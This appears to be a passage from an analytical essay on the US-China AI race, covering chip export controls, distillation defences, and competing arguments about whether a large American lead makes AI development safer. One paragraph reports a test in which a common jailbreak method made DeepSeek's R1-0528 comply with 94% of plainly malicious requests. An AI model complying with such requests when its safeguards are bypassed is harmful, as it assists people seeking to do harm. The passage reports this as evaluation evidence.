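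A steady rise in capability could still hide a large increase in spending, because developers may have to spend more and more to sustain it. That increase would not prove that Chinese competition mattered, because American developers also compete with each other and serve growing numbers of customers. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that China's advances have intensified pressure on American rivals, which is plausible but doesn't establish how much of their spending that pressure explains.

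The clearer American response was to hinder the laggards. Companies strengthened their defences against distillation, Anthropic campaigned for tighter chip controls, and the government issued the remote-access rule four months after Kimi K3 appeared. The contest models described earlier leave out this kind of response, because in them a leader can respond to a closer rival only by changing its own effort. If a government gave public compute to a foreign laggard, the leader's government might try to cancel out the benefit.

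### Why this is a weak test

The prize for winning became much larger while the controls were in force. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In the basic model, with two developers and r = 1, a gap that wide makes total spending 69% lower than it would be between equal rivals. But spending is also proportional to the prize, so a prize 3.3 times as large would offset the whole reduction and hide the gap's effect. The arrival of reasoning models could easily have raised expected profits by that much.

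Smuggling chips and renting them overseas kept the gap in access narrower than the export controls were meant to make it. China's government narrowed it further by putting tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Critics of the controls think they spur such efforts, but Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. Either way, public money could have replaced private effort that the controls discouraged, and this wouldn't be visible in the capability scores.

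Chinese developers also compete with one another. If the controls raise all their costs equally, the basic model predicts that they will spend no less on this competition, because their spending depends only on the ratio of their costs. Moonshot, for example, may still have good reason to try to beat DeepSeek even if it has little hope of beating OpenAI.

The November 2026 rule is a better test than the earlier controls because it took effect on a known date and most affects companies that rent chips abroad. A researcher could compare these companies' spending and releases over the next year with those of Chinese developers that rely on chips in China. The distillation crackdown happened at the same time, but it should affect both groups.

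### The case for a large lead

Anthropic wants America and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, in large part because it fears that China's government would use advanced AI for repression, hacking and war, and believes democracies should set the rules for the technology.

The paper also argues that a close race is less safe, which matches the race models in which a leader cuts corners as a rival catches up. If Chinese and American models were equally capable, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release products without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would give democracies time to set rules and more influence over safety in China.

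As evidence that a close race makes developers careless, Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In one CAISI test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. These are good reasons to worry about Chinese models, but they don't support the claim about close races, since they fit equally well with the view that developers cut corners because they are behind.

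A lead over China also wouldn't give any American developer a lead over the others. The export controls don't hinder OpenAI and Google, which are among Anthropic's closest rivals. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, several American laboratories are at the frontier and the country's lead is still growing, so none of them has slowed down. The lead would make the race safer only if those companies agreed to use it for safety, or their government made them. Anthropic would also profit from weaker Chinese competition, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

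### The case that denial drives the race

The Cairo Review blames much of the rivalry on the chip controls themselves. It says American officials came to believe that the first country with human-level AI would gain a decisive advantage, and they restricted chips to keep China from getting there first. Officials in Beijing know of this belief but have probably not thought through its implications. The essay calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy and warns that neither government may want to cooperate on slowing it down. It also cites a 2017 warning by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

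The essay recommends direct talks between the two governments, membership for Chinese companies in industry safety groups, and fewer controls on some hardware, such as chips for running finished models, to build trust. It shows that the controls and the rivalry grew over the same period, but not whether either caused the other. China was already investing heavily in chips before 2022, and American companies would probably have raced each other without any Chinese competitor.

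*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a more precise argument against seeking a large lead. It accepts the usual reasons for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. A country about to lose the race would then face a threat to its existence, and might attack its rival's data centres before the work was finished. One of the few things that could hold it back is a belief that it can still win, which requires a close race. A commanding lead could therefore make war more likely, whereas Anthropic expects it to deter aggression.

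Katzke and Futerman don't favour a close race either, because it would pressure countries to build superintelligence before anyone could control it. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to. The remedy is then an agreement with inspections, and they think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary uses of AI.

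All of this depends on the advantage arriving suddenly. If AI improves military power gradually, a trailing country has time to catch up and much less reason to attack. Anthropic says the competition has no finish line, which fits gradual improvement better, but it also expects that an early lead will last once AI speeds up its own development. If that is right, a trailing country would have reason to act while it still could.
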